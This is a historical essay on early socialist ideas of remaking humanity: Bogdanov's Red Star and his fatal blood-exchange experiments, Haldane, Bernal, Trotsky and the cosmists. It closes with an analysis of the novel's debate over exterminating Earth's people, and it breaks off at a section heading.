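# Early socialist visions of machine and posthuman futures: Bogdanov, Trotsky, Haldane, Bernal and Soviet cosmism

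## The writers, their politics and the ideas they shared

Between 1908 and 1929 a handful of socialist writers in Russia and Britain published books in which a planned society changes the human species as well as the economy. They expected people to take charge of their own bodies, their reproduction and eventually their minds, much as a socialist government would take charge of factories and farms. Some thought humanity might then give way to something better. The best known are Alexander Bogdanov, Leon Trotsky, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. The two Russians had around them a looser set of thinkers whom later writers grouped as Soviet cosmists because they linked the conquest of death with the settlement of space.

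An old objection to socialism is that human nature makes it unworkable because people are too selfish or lazy. Socialists usually answered that people behave badly because they live in bad conditions. These writers went further and thought human nature itself, including the body, could be changed. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* attributes this idea to Bernal, who held that human desires and scientific discovery each promote the other's growth. If so, what people want now is a poor guide to what they will want later.

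### Who they were when they wrote

Bogdanov (1873–1928), whose real name was Alexander Malinovsky, received his medical degree from Kharkov University in 1899, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's biographical entry on him. The police then arrested him, and he spent three years in exile in northern Russia, working as a psychiatrist. In 1903 he joined the Bolsheviks, the wing of the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party that Lenin led, and he sat on their Central Committee from 1905 to 1907. *Bogdanov (Malinovsky), Aleksandr Aleksandrovich* ranks him second only to Lenin in those years. He was therefore a leading Bolshevik when he published *Red Star*, his novel about a socialist Mars, in 1908.

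Bogdanov wanted to rebuild Marxism on newer theories of knowledge. Lenin thought this a betrayal of materialism, and the quarrel ended in Bogdanov's expulsion in 1909. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bogdanov, Alexander* states that the party expelled him. EBSCO's *Aleksandr Aleksandrovich Bogdanov* states that he was expelled from the Bolshevik Center, the faction's leading body, which is probably more exact, since the Bolsheviks were still one wing of a larger party. He left organised politics in 1911 and served as an army doctor in the First World War. After the revolution he became the theorist of a movement for a separate "proletarian culture", and in 1926 he organised an institute for blood transfusion in Moscow. Its present-day successor, the National Medical Research Center for Hematology, lists him as its first director.

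Trotsky (1879–1940) was the only one of the four without a scientific profession. He was a revolutionary and journalist who joined the Bolsheviks only in 1917, a few months before they took power. He wrote *Literature and Revolution*, which closes with his picture of a remade humanity, in the summers of 1922 and 1923, while he was commissar for war and head of the Red Army. He therefore wrote as a member of a government, while the other three imagined what some future government might do. He lost the war post in January 1925, and Stalin drove him out of the country in 1929.

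Haldane (1892–1964) was moving from physiology to genetics when he read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society, on 4 February 1923. It became the short book *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*. He had been a socialist since the First World War, but he did not openly support the Communist Party of Great Britain until 1937. He declared in 1938 that he thought Marxism true, joined the party in 1942 and left in 1950. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, therefore call the 1920s his "pre-Marxist days". In his 1926 essay "On Being the Right Size", he wrote that he could no more picture a completely socialised British Empire than an elephant turning somersaults. Aylward and colleagues also report that, as an Oxford student in 1913, he sat on the founding council of the university's eugenics society, which bears more directly on *Daedalus*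 than his later party membership does.

Bernal (1901–1971) was an Irish-born crystallographer, a scientist who uses X-rays to find out how atoms are arranged in a solid. He worked out the structure of graphite in 1924 and became Cambridge's first lecturer in structural crystallography in 1927. He published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in 1929, while still in his twenties. He had become a socialist as a student and joined the Communist Party in 1923, but whether he still belonged to it in 1929 is uncertain. Biographers say his membership lapsed in 1927, when he returned to Cambridge, and resumed only in 1933, which would put him outside the party when the book appeared. Graham Stevenson's *Bernal J D* (2009) says he formally let it lapse in 1933, possibly because his scientific work was becoming sensitive. Both accounts may be right, since one biographer suspects that he lost his card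 again soon after renewing it.

The evidence about Bernal's convictions is better than the evidence about his party membership. Hilary Rose and Steven Rose (2017), in *Red Scientist*, describe the book as "written before and while he was becoming a Marxist", although they also record that he joined the party in the 1920s. The two are compatible, since many people join a party before they study its theory. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, in the London Review of Books' *J.D. Bernal*, writes that in the 1920s Bernal, though a Communist, accepted that either a "rationalised capitalism" or Soviet planning could satisfy human needs. The Depression ended that even-handedness, as did the international history of science congress held in London in 1931. Sheehan, in *J D Bernal*, treats the congress as pivotal in his development, because there he met Nikolai Bukharin and a Soviet delegation whose philosophy,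 science and politics seemed to him to form a unified whole. The book had come out two years earlier, so it is a mistake to read it as the work of the Stalinist he later became.

The cosmists had no common politics. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), the Moscow librarian who originated much of their thinking, was a devout Orthodox Christian and not a socialist. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a provincial schoolteacher, worked out the theory of rocket flight under the tsar and became famous under the Soviets. The Biocosmists, a small group of the early 1920s, came out of Russian anarchism and demanded immortality and free movement in space as rights.

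The label "Marxist tradition" therefore fits some of these writers better than others. Bogdanov and Trotsky wrote as Marxists for other Marxists, although Lenin objected to Bogdanov's philosophy. Haldane was not yet writing as a Marxist in 1923, Bernal was moving toward Marxism, and Fedorov was outside the tradition entirely. Party membership doesn't settle how well the label fits, because a writer could draw on Marx without joining a party, or join one and argue from other premises.

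### Where the ideas came from

The obvious Marxist source is a passage in *Capital Volume One* that describes labour as a process between people and nature, in which a person sets arms, legs, head and hands in motion to turn natural materials to human use. Marx wrote that a person who changes the outside world in this way "at the same time changes his own nature" and develops powers that had been slumbering. He seems to have meant the growth of skills and capacities, since nothing in the passage concerns redesigned bodies.

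Engels gave the thought a biological form in *Dialectics of Nature*. In a chapter on the descent of humans from apes, written in 1876, he said that "labour created man himself". In his account, apes that walked upright had their hands free for work, became more skilful with them, and passed the improvement on to their offspring. Working together gave these creatures something to say to one another, so they developed speech, and labour and speech together enlarged the brain. Geneticists later rejected the step about inheritance, because the effects of a parent's practice do not pass into the child's germ cells. A socialist who accepted the new genetics could still hope to change the species, but only by some means other than work, such as acting on reproduction.

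In both passages, human nature changes as a by-product of things people do for other reasons. Between 1908 and 1929, the later writers made changing it an aim. A socialist might naturally think that if people can plan production, which was once unplanned, they should also plan their own evolution. But this aim goes beyond Marx and Engels, and it needs arguments that neither of them supplied.

Charles Darwin was the other main source of these ideas. The Marxist writer Chris Harman notes how much Engels's essay owed to the science of its day, including *On the Origin of Species* (1859) and *The Descent of Man* (1871). After Darwin, educated readers could no longer assume that the present human form was final, because if people had evolved from apes, they might evolve into something else. But natural selection is slow. In 1924 Haldane published the first of a series of papers on the mathematics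 of selection and applied it to the peppered moth, whose black form had spread in sooty Manchester. He calculated that for black moths to rise from about 1 per cent of the population to about 99 per cent in 48 generations, they had to be 50 per cent more fertile than the grey ones. Moths take half a century to go through 48 generations. Humans, at 25 years per generation, would need 1,200 years, even under far stronger selection than any human population is likely to face. Anyone who wanted to see the species improve within a few lifetimes had to look for a faster method.

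The word "superman" came from Friedrich Nietzsche. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–1885), the prophet Zarathustra teaches that man is something to be overcome and that the superman is the goal. Nietzsche meant a rare individual who creates his own values, and he despised socialism as a morality of the herd. Socialists who borrowed the superman, as Trotsky did by name, had to reverse the idea by applying it to a whole population instead of a rare individual.

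H. G. Wells, the novelist and socialist, mattered more to Haldane and Bernal. In *Anticipations* (1901) and *The Discovery of the Future* (1902) he had shown how to write about the future by reasoning forward from science and technology. Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* contrasts this method with forecasts that start from religion, superstition or the class struggle. That contrast should trouble a Marxist, since Marx's own account of the future starts from class struggle. Rose and Rose place Bernal in an English socialist tradition that ran through Wells, George Bernard Shaw and the social reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb, and that they describe as trusting exceptionally talented people to plan a better world. Marx had insisted that workers must free themselves, so the two kinds of socialism are compatible only up to the question of who does the planning.

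Haldane and Bernal also shared a publisher. Haldane's *Daedalus* was the first book in To-day and To-morrow, a series of short books about the future that C. K. Ogden edited for the London firm Kegan Paul between 1923 and 1931. Bernal's book appeared in the series in 1929. Each author described the present state of a subject and projected it forward, usually by about a lifetime. The subjects ranged from war and the family to swearing, clothes and sleep. Ego Media counts 110 volumes, while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *To-day and To-morrow* counts 86. The second book, Bertrand Russell's *Icarus; or, the Future of Science* (1924), was a gloomy reply to Haldane, though the publisher advertised it as a companion. According to Oxford University Press' *To-Day and To-Morrow* (2019), most of the writers were socially progressive, and the series contained both "chilling eugenics" and some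 of the period's best criticism of eugenic science.

Ogden's authors wrote for educated readers who wanted to be surprised, and they were not always entirely serious. Neither Haldane nor Bernal was drafting a party programme, so a startling sentence in either man's book may be a forecast, a wish or a provocation, and readers need some care to tell which.

### Some terms

A few words recur in discussions of these writers, mostly in senses that came later. A *successor* is a being or society that comes after present humanity and takes over its leading place, whether it descends from humans or humans built it. A *posthuman* is a being descended from humans, or made from one, that has changed too much to count as a member of the present species. A being can be both, but a machine that took over from humanity would be only a successor, and a few altered people living among billions of unaltered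 ones might be only posthuman. The British writers mostly had altered descendants in mind. Ego Media points out that Haldane, like almost all the series' authors, did not foresee the computer, although by 1940 he was writing about "Machines That Think".

*Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. The biologist Julian Huxley, a friend of Haldane's since their schooldays, popularized the word in a 1957 essay, so none of these writers could have called himself a transhumanist in 1923 or 1929.

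*Eugenics* is the attempt to improve a human population by influencing who has children or which germ cells go into making them. Francis Galton, a pioneer of research on heredity, coined the word in 1883. Eugenics works on the next generation, while a transhumanist may want to alter people already alive, but a plan to redesign children is both eugenic and transhumanist. Eugenics had supporters on the left as well as among the Nazis. Rose and Rose write that it attracted numerous left-wing scientists, along with reformers such as the birth-control campaigner Marie Stopes and William Beveridge, an architect of the British welfare state.

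### Possible, likely, welcome

Much of the argument about these books concerns three claims that are easy to confuse: that successors to humanity are possible, that they are likely, and that people should welcome them.

Whether something is possible, such as growing a fetus outside the womb or keeping a brain alive without its body, is a question for biology and engineering. A novel about Martians cannot settle it. Whether it is likely also depends on politics, money and desire. People may leave a possible thing undone for centuries because nobody wants it, nobody will pay for it, or their civilisation collapses first. Whether to welcome a successor is a question about values, which laboratory work cannot settle. Anyone answering it has to say by what measure the newcomers are better and what becomes of the people they replace. Welcoming them can mean anything from not standing in the way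 to actively helping, and a person might accept the first and refuse the second.

Russell shows that someone can accept one of these claims without accepting another. In *Icarus* he did not doubt that science would give people great power over human life, but he feared that those who already ruled would use that power for their own ends. One can also hold the reverse, that a wiser species would be good but will never exist.

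Marxists had a particular reason to confuse predicting a future with recommending it. If history moves through stages, each higher than the one before, then showing what comes next also recommends it, and resistance looks backward. The word "fit" can cause the same confusion in popular Darwinism. To a biologist, the fitter form is the one that leaves more offspring in a given place at a given time, which does not make it better in general. Black moths, for example, were fitter than grey ones in Victorian Manchester because there was soot on the trees.

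## Shared blood and a self-adjusting economy: Bogdanov's Mars

Bogdanov took parts of his fictional Mars seriously enough to spend his last years testing one of them, the exchange of blood, on himself. His novel *Red Star* came out in St Petersburg in 1908, after the defeat of the 1905 revolution. In his introduction to the 1984 English translation, Richard Stites cites a rank-and-file Bolshevik who remembered that he and his comrades had read it with enormous enthusiasm, as a sign that the uprising would resume. He later admitted that they had overlooked its main subject, how to organise society once the revolution had succeeded.

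The narrator, Leonid, is a 27-year-old Bolshevik in the Russia of 1905. A comrade called Menni, who hides his eyes behind dark glasses, recruits him for a secret scientific society and takes him to Mars in a ship lifted by a substance that planets repel. Menni turns out to be a Martian. On Mars, Leonid finds a communist society without a state, money or separate nations, and he tours a factory, a children's colony, an art museum and a hospital. He falls in love with Netti, a doctor he had taken for a man. Then he learns that the Martians have debated exterminating humanity, kills the one who proposed it, and returns to Russia, where he rejoins the fighting.

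### Planning by published figures

A small building beside the factory has tables of figures on its walls. On the day Leonid visits, machine-building has a surplus of 968,757 man-hours a day, including 11,325 of skilled labour. Clothing is short by 392,685 hours, footwear by 79,360 and the Institute of Statistics itself by 3,078. Some of the figures change while Leonid is talking. Menni explains that they change every hour because in that time several thousand workers announce that they want to switch jobs.

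The Institute's agencies throughout the economy track the goods entering and leaving the stockpiles, and the output and workforce of every enterprise. From these figures it works out how much the planet will need over a given period and how many hours of labour that will take. It compares this with the hours people are already working and publishes the difference for each trade in a table that is revised every hour. Someone who would enjoy making clothes about as much as making machines can then see where help is needed and move there. As people move, the shortage shrinks, the next table shows a smaller one, and fewer people follow. Engineers call this feedback. The result of a process changes what the process does next, as when a thermostat cuts the heating once a room is warm. The hourly revision matters because if the same table stayed up for a month, far too many people might leave for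 the clothing factories.

On these figures, machine-building could supply the 475,123 hours that clothing, footwear and the Institute lack and still have more than half its surplus left. Skills are harder to match. Clothing needs 21,380 hours from experienced repairers of special machines and 7,852 from experts in organisation, together well over twice the skilled labour that machine-building can spare. Volunteers would still need training, so these shortages could not be filled within an hour.

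Workers choose their own jobs rather than being assigned them by the machines. One worker is so fascinated by the factory's giant hammer that he operates it for the whole working day, about fifteen Earth hours, in an industry that already has more labour than it needs. When Leonid asks whether the man should cut down, Menni laughs and asks why he alone should restore the balance. Netti has warned him about his health, since another operator nearly threw himself under the hammer the year before, but nobody orders him to stop. People also decide what to build. If a meeting of experts wants a new scientific project, or the residents of a city want to decorate a building, the Institute publishes the labour required and volunteers fly in. Even the calculations need human judgement, because the statisticians have to estimate, before they have any data, how a new machine will change the demand for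 labour in the industry that uses it, in machine-building and perhaps in the production of materials.

People are equally free to consume as much as they want. Leonid expects this to wreck the statistics. Menni answers that one person may suddenly eat three times as much as usual or get through ten suits in ten days, but a population of billions does not. This holds if people's consumption varies independently, because the random variation in the total grows with the square root of the number of people, while the total grows with the number itself. If each of a billion people typically strays from the average by as much as the average itself, the total will typically stray by only about one part in 31,600. But if a cold winter or a rumour of shortages makes millions of people want coats in the same week, their extra demands add up instead of cancelling out. The Institute does build in a reserve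 of up to 5 per cent in essential industries, so a published shortage is only a shortfall from a target with some slack in it. The reserve would cover a modest surge in demand but not a panic.

Leonid also wonders why anyone works at all. Menni replies that work is a natural need for a mature member of Martian society, but his history of the system gives a less flattering explanation. Two hundred years earlier, collective labour could barely satisfy people's needs, and the working day was compulsory. As machines improved, the Martians shortened it, and they abolished the obligation only when every branch had labour to spare. The average working day is now four to six Earth hours. Voluntary labour therefore came after abundance, and the tables alone could not have produced it. On a poor planet they would show shortages everywhere and no surplus.

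Bogdanov's Mars may run short of resources again. Enno, a Martian who sailed with Leonid, tells him that the coal ran out seventy years ago, and that the Martians then felled much of their forest, which damaged the climate for decades. Iron ore was nearly exhausted fifty years later. Statisticians now expect a food shortage within thirty years unless chemists learn to make protein from inorganic matter. Leonid suggests having fewer children, but Enno regards that as surrender to nature. The Institute can forecast the shortage, but its forecasts don't determine whether the Martians should accept a smaller population, an option they have already rejected.

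### Gastev's workers and Zamyatin's citizens

After 1917 some Bolsheviks wanted to run factories very differently. Aleksei Gastev, a metalworker and poet, admired the methods of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who timed a worker's movements and prescribed the most efficient ones. In 1919 Gastev pictured a working class so standardised that letters or numbers could stand for individual workers, as they do for machine parts. He thought of this uniformity as the psychology of the proletariat and welcomed it.

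Bogdanov replied the same year. In proletarian cooperation as he understood it, "the roles of organizing and fulfilling are not divided", and everyone takes part in both. People would follow a comrade because they recognised that person's competence, and the leader would change with the task. *Aleksandr Bogdanov and Systems Theory* likewise describes his political goal as a society that has overcome the division between organisers and organised. Gastev's scheme would entrench that division, because someone has to set the standard that the standardised workers meet.

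Bogdanov's Mars avoids this danger mainly through short hours and frequent changes of job. The Institute of Statistics is a less clear case. Its statisticians can't give orders, which limits their power considerably, but everyone relies on figures that few people could check. Later Soviet critics complained that *Red Star* and its 1913 prequel, *Engineer Menni*, gave engineers too large a role and workers too small a one.

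Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We* (1920) is the best-known satire on this kind of future. Its citizens have numbers for names, live in glass buildings and follow a common timetable, even for sex. Stites calls it an emphatic repudiation of Bogdanov's utopia, but the numbers and the timetable are much closer to Gastev's ideas. They also predate both men's theories. *An Evening in the Year 2217*, a 1906 Russian story by N. Fedorov (not the cosmist librarian), already had numbered citizens and sex by appointment. Stites thinks Bogdanov may have had such warnings in mind when he wrote.

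Zamyatin's satire does fit parts of *Red Star*, however. Martian meetings usually reach unanimous decisions very quickly. Actors in modern Martian plays show so little emotion that Leonid responds only to dramas set in the distant past. Perhaps fully reasonable people would agree that quickly, as Bogdanov seems to have believed, but a visitor would see much the same thing in a society where people had stopped voicing objections.

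### Tektology, and what Lenin objected to

Bogdanov wanted a single theory to cover both the factory and the living body. He called it tektology, a word he took from the German biologist Ernst Haeckel, and defined it as a general science of how any system, living or social, is organised. Soboleva (2022), in *The Culture as System*, writes that it ranges from physics and chemistry to linguistics and economics, and treats every phenomenon as a process of organisation or disorganisation. Historians often cite tektology as a forerunner of cybernetics, the later study of control and communication in machines and animals.

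Conjugation is a good example of the method. Biologists use the word for the joining of two single-celled organisms that exchange material. Bogdanov used it for any joining of two systems that changes both. Two cells, two people who exchange blood and two workers who pool their skills are all examples of one process, and what a scientist learns about one may suggest something to try with another. The German sociologist Johann Plenge attacked the German edition of *Tektology*, and Soboleva places his attack within a wider complaint that Bogdanov explained very different things by the same few structures. The complaint is fair if he took the analogy as proof, because an analogy between cells and people may be a reason for doing an experiment but can't predict the result.

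Tektology was based on the philosophy that Lenin attacked in *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* (1909). The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach had argued that science describes regular connections within experience, not a material world behind it. Bogdanov developed this into a view he called empiriomonism, in which the physical world is experience that people have organised collectively. A table is objective because it has a place in everyone's experience, unlike a dream, which only one person has.

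Lenin objected that the Earth existed long before anyone could experience it, so it cannot be made of organised experience. He added that religion also organises the experience of many people, so Catholic doctrine would count as true by Bogdanov's test. The dispute had practical importance for Marxists because, if the physical world depends on how people organise their experience, economic conditions might seem to depend on it too, and a change of outlook could then replace a revolution.

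Bogdanov answered in *Faith and Science* (1910) that Lenin's belief in absolute truth was itself a kind of religious faith, which treated the words of Marx and Engels as scripture. He saw truths as tools that people in each period made to organise their experience. Catholicism had once organised people's experience, he argued, but it could not organise what modern science and industry had since discovered. This is a reasonable answer about religion, because it explains how a widely shared belief can lose its claim to truth. It helps less with the early Earth, which existed without any society to organise it.

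The two men were also quarrelling about tactics. In 1907 and 1908 Bogdanov still hoped for an armed rising and opposed Bolshevik participation in the new parliament, while Lenin thought the revolution was over. Historians disagree about whether Lenin wrote mainly to protect the Bolsheviks' reputation for orthodoxy or to discredit a rival. Lenin was still hostile in 1913, when he wrote to the novelist Maxim Gorky that *Engineer Menni* was one more case of "Machism and idealism".

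### Mutual blood exchange

At the hospital, Leonid asks how Martians stay young for so long. Netti says their life expectancy has doubled in two hundred years, partly through better living conditions but mainly through a procedure that renews life. Doctors connect the circulatory systems of two people and pump the blood of each into the other.

Netti's case for exchanging blood starts with single cells. When they have lost their vigour in unchanging surroundings, they fuse in pairs and recover the ability to reproduce. Higher plants and animals combine material from two parents in each embryo. Doctors on Earth know that blood serum can carry resistance to a disease from one body to another. Netti reasons that whole blood should carry more than serum, and that two people who exchange it should each receive elements they lacked. Netti claims that the new blood goes on living in the body and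 regenerates all its tissues.

Leonid asks whether young blood makes old people young. Netti answers that it does to an extent, but not altogether, because a body consists of more than blood. Netti says that the young partner does not age, because a vigorous body quickly overcomes the weakness in old blood and keeps whatever is useful. This assumes that the exchange benefits both partners and harms neither, which an experiment would have to show. Red blood cells also survive only about four months, and donor antibodies usually fade within weeks or months, so a single exchange is unlikely to have the lasting effect that Netti describes.

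Netti contrasts blood exchange with transfusion on Earth, which "smacks of philanthropy" because a person with plenty of blood gives some to a person in need. Martians also give blood this way after accidents, but in an exchange both people give and both expect to gain. Netti calls it a "comradely" exchange of life that extends from ideas to the body. Conn (2020) argues in *Economic Circulations* that shared blood makes Martian society a single organism, in which blood circulates as a commodity. "Commodity" is the wrong word, because nobody on Mars buys or sells anything. Conn also grants that the plot does not depend on blood exchange.

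Bogdanov himself came to make large claims for the procedure. Morozova (2020), in *«Physiological collectivism» of Alexander Bogdanov*, quotes a lecture in which he said that it broke through the limits of physiological individuality. He argued that as little as a tenth of a person's blood could change the course of that person's life for a long time. He expected the main obstacle to be psychological, because individualists would recoil from mixing with someone else's life and fear losing themselves. In his view, the procedure enlarged them.

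### The Moscow trials

On a trip to England in 1921, Bogdanov studied the latest work on transfusion and bought instruments. By 1923 he was conducting blood exchanges in secret, according to Howell's (2011) review of Nikolai Krementsov's history *A Martian Stranded on Earth*. He began with family and friends, including his wife, an army doctor he knew from the front, a gynaecologist and some students. New Humanist's *From Soviet scientists to tech moguls* also lists Lenin's sister. The political police arrested him in 1923 because they suspected him of links with an opposition group called Workers' Truth, though he first supposed that the blood exchanges were the reason.

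Three years later the same state gave him an institute. He and Nikolai Semashko, the health commissar, had proposed it in a joint note, and in late 1925 Stalin asked him to organise it. The government approved the plan in February 1926 and provided a merchant's mansion in Moscow. Rejuvenation was a popular subject, and many party officials were worn out by years of prison, exile and overwork. Morozova reviews several theories about Stalin's motives, including the military value of transfusion and a wish to win the support of Bogdanov's friends in the party. She thinks it more likely that the leadership wanted to keep a restless man busy with something far from politics, although she accepts that nobody may ever know.

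Bogdanov took part in eleven blood exchanges before the one that killed him, and in five of them he received 900 millilitres, according to the National Medical Research Center for Hematology. He suffered no bad reaction at first and thought the effects quite satisfactory. In 1927 he published *The Struggle for Viability*, a 159-page book. Sokolov (1927) noted in *A. Bogdanov. The Struggle for Viability* that the book connected transfusion with the fight against the body's general decline.

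None of this is good evidence that the exchanges worked. Bogdanov was judging his own health, knew he had received the treatment and had believed in it for nearly twenty years. A fair test would have compared people who exchanged blood with similar people who only went through the same preparations, preferably with an examiner who did not know who had exchanged blood. The trials had no such controls, so they could not separate the effect of the blood from hope, rest or ordinary changes in health.

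On 24 March 1928 Bogdanov exchanged blood with Lev Koldomasov, a 21-year-old student who had tuberculosis and had suffered from malaria. Each man received nearly a litre of the other's blood. Within about three hours both were seriously ill, with signs that their red blood cells were breaking down. Koldomasov recovered and lived for more than fifty more years. Bogdanov recorded his own symptoms until shortly before he died of kidney failure two weeks later.

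Rumours of suicide and poisoning followed. *This cruel planet is my home from now on*, a blog essay by bheater based partly on Krementsov's book, blames the student's tuberculosis and malaria, but neither infection could have taken hold in three hours. Modern doctors whose work Morozova cites suspect that the two men's blood was incompatible in the rhesus factor, a protein on the red blood cells that some people lack. Doctors in 1928 could test for the main blood groups but did not know about this protein. A person who lacks it does not usually react to a first transfusion of blood that has it, but may form antibodies and react violently to a later one. If Bogdanov had formed antibodies during his eleven earlier exchanges, they would have attacked the cells he received from Koldomasov. They would also have entered Koldomasov's body in Bogdanov's plasma, which would explain why both men fell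 ill. Nobody could test for the protein then, so this is an inference, though a good one. If it is right, the twelfth exchange was fatal because of the earlier ones, and Bogdanov had recommended regular exchanges for everyone.

The case also bears on Bogdanov's quarrel with Lenin. The rhesus factor had its effect in 1928, although it was not yet part of any human experience, however well organised. Bogdanov might have answered that its later discovery was just what he meant by organising experience better.

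The newspapers presented his death as a heroic sacrifice, and the government named the institute after him within a week. Krementsov is less admiring, and according to Morozova he argues that Bogdanov came to lead the institute by historical accident and that other people later made it the centre of a national transfusion service. Andrei Vorobyov, who directed the institute's successor from 1987 to 2011, replies that Bogdanov wrote about transfusion as a treatment long beforehand and did create the institute. They disagree mostly about how much credit Bogdanov deserves. Soviet medicine kept one-way transfusion, which Netti had thought too much like charity, and did not adopt mutual exchange as ordinary practice.

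### Whether endless life is worth having

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that Bogdanov's experiments were clearly meant to explore the possibility of immortality. Morozova sides with scholars who say that he never promised eternal life. He wrote of slowing or halting decline and of prolonging the service of a "precious living machine", which supports her view. He had also published a story in which immortality is a disaster.

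Bogdanov's *Immortality Day* (1912) takes place a thousand years after a chemist named Fride discovered an injection that renews the body forever. Fride has since mastered sculpture, literature, astronomy and philosophy, then returned to chemistry and solved its last great problem. He has about fifty children and two thousand grandchildren, but loves them only abstractly, as one might love humanity. He can predict what his eighteenth wife will say when they part, because he has heard it from so many women before her. He reflects that the brain has a limited number of neurons, so perhaps it can produce only a limited number of thoughts and feelings before it must repeat itself.

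The first part of this reasoning is sound, since a brain with a finite number of possible states must eventually repeat one if it runs for ever. But even if each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons could only be on or off, there would be two to the power of 86 billion combinations, and a brain would go through only a tiny fraction of them in a thousand years. An exact repetition would not be boring either, because anyone who remembered the first occasion would be in a different state on the second. Fride suffers because new experiences resemble old ones and he remembers the old ones too well, which may have more to do with his character than with immortality.

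A younger chemist, Lynch, suggests renewing the cells of the brain so that Fride can begin again. Fride refuses because the renewed person would have none of his thoughts, feelings or desires. A stranger would live in his place, and Fride, who abolished death, would in effect have died. This objection is strong against a sudden and complete renewal but weaker against a gradual one, since people lose many of the interests and memories of their youth without supposing that they have died. If Fride could forget and change slowly enough, he might avoid both boredom and replacement.

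Fride chooses to die instead. Medicine can now revive corpses, so he chains himself to a stake and burns. As he struggles to get free, the flames hiss his own complaint, that everything repeats itself. Bogdanov was probably mocking him a little, and Fride's despair is not necessarily Bogdanov's settled opinion. But in *Red Star*, too, some people decide they have lived long enough. The Martian hospital has a beautiful room where anyone with a clear mind may end their life painlessly, and many old people use it when their strength begins to fail.

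Fride also differs from the Martians in that he lives in a private villa, works alone and has no problems left to solve. Enno finds the meaning of each life in the life of the whole society and in its unfinished struggle with nature. If Enno is right, a very long life is bearable as long as there is still shared work to do. But Enno also expects the population to keep growing, on a planet that may run short of food within thirty years.

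## Whether a higher civilisation may destroy a lower one: the debate in Red Star

Later in the novel, the food shortage that Enno predicts becomes an argument for killing everyone on Earth. Leonid is back at work after a breakdown when Netti leaves for Venus. He doesn't understand why, but suspects the reason lies in a recent congress of the Colonial Group, which organises voyages between planets. A librarian tells him that nobody took detailed minutes. He slips into the sound archive, finds recordings of all fifteen sessions, and plays the sixth.

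The Institute of Statistics opens the session with a report that repeats the forecast Enno gave Leonid. Because nobody can promise artificial protein in time, the Institute wants to settle large numbers of Martians on another planet and asks the congress to choose between Earth and Venus.

### Sterni's case for extermination

Bogdanov gives the first speech to Sterni, a scientist and Netti's former husband, who speaks with mathematical precision. Sterni rules out Venus at once because its heat, storms, earthquakes and unknown bacteria would kill more settlers than any rational society should accept. Earth has no such natural obstacles, and he puts its riches at eight times those of Mars, but people already live there.

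Sterni does not expect the people of Earth to give up any land, although even their most advanced nations use only a small part of what they hold. Taking it by force would be easy at first, he argues, because rays from the engine of a single Martian ship could wipe out two or three armies in minutes. But defeat makes people more patriotic, and losing territory would unite the whole planet against the settlers. The Martians would have to evict tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would starve because Earth's economy could not quickly provide for them elsewhere. The survivors would turn to terrorism. Earth's scientists also know about radioactivity and might work out how to build the Martians' main weapon, which would give victory to whichever side struck a few minutes earlier.

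Years of this would make the settlers suspicious, vengeful and cruel, and their colony would become "a militaristic republic" among peoples who hated it. After heavy losses, they would exterminate their neighbours anyway. Sterni thinks that beings who can foresee this should carry out the extermination at the start.

Until then the Martians had favoured the gentler plan of helping Earth become socialist. Sterni sees two ways of doing so and expects both to fail. If the Martians gave Earth their technology, the ruling classes would get it first, since they own the factories and command the loyalty of 99 per cent of scientists and engineers. They would use the new weapons to provoke the workers into a premature rising and crush it. If the Martians fought beside the workers, they would win some easy victories, but the workers are a minority even in the most advanced countries, and everyone else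 would turn on them.

Sterni also argues that Mars cannot wait for Earth to change by itself. He expects a series of separate revolutions, some of which will fail. Where socialists do win, they will be surrounded by hostile capitalist countries, and years of encirclement, terror and militarism will deform their socialism so badly that even they may refuse to live peacefully with Martians. Meanwhile, Mars will have 15 to 20 million people too many in thirty years, and 20 to 25 million more every year after that. As evidence about Earth's socialists, Sterni cites Leonid, whom Menni chose from many candidates and whom life on Mars soon drove mad.

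Besides these predictions, Sterni's conclusion depends on the value judgement that a higher form of life must not be sacrificed for a lower one. He says that fewer than a few million people on Earth are consciously striving for a truly human life, and that the Martians cannot give up the birth of tens or hundreds of millions of their own people to save them. He argues that Earth's socialists must die with the rest, because no weapon could spare them while killing the others, and any who survived would never forgive the killing. He denies that this would be cruel, since the victims would suffer less than they constantly make one another suffer.

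Sterni's forecast about the settlers is probably the most persuasive part of his speech, but it is a reason to leave Earth alone. It supports extermination only if the Martians have to settle Earth, and they have to do so only if Mars must keep growing. Sterni considers halting population growth instead, but rejects it because it would impair the whole development of Martian life. He also fears that guerrilla war would brutalise a few colonists, yet he assumes that the Martians could kill everyone on Earth and remain as humane as before.

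### Netti's reply

Sterni has said that there is only one Life in the universe, and that it will be richer if Martian socialism develops in place of Earth's. Netti answers that Sterni wants to destroy "an entire individual type of life", which nobody could bring back. She argues that Earth's people have a different natural environment, history and possibilities, so if the Martians killed them, they would fill the space without replacing what had been there. She looks forward to a union of the two worlds, which would produce a variety that neither could reach alone. Her reasoning resembles her defence of blood exchange, in which two people gain because each has something the other lacks.

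She then concedes that if Earth's people differed from the Martians only in their level of development, "one might be able to agree" with Sterni, because a lower stage is worth giving up for a higher one. She rests her case on the claim that they also differ in other ways.

To support her view, Netti reinterprets the faults that Sterni listed. She argues that Earth receives eight times as much energy from the sun as Mars does (about right for the planets as wholes, since Earth is larger and nearer) and therefore has more species, more peoples and more conflict. Its many languages divide people, but they have also freed ideas from particular words. Its philosophers have roughly anticipated some of the Martians' scientific discoveries, and peoples who surpassed the Martians' ancestors in philosophy may one day surpass the Martians in science. Much of this is guesswork, since Netti cannot know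 what Earth will achieve. When she argues that ruthless struggle made Earth's early capitalism develop faster, she also comes close to excusing the cruelty.

She also accuses Sterni of judging humanity by counting the righteous. This recalls Genesis, where God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, but Sterni is harsher because he would kill the righteous too.

To address the food shortage, Netti proposes more research on protein and an attempt to settle Venus. If both fail, she says, the Martians must limit births for a time, as a midwife sacrifices an unborn child to save the mother. Enno had called limiting births a surrender, so Netti is asking her audience to give up something that many of them connect with the meaning of their lives.

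### The decision and the murder

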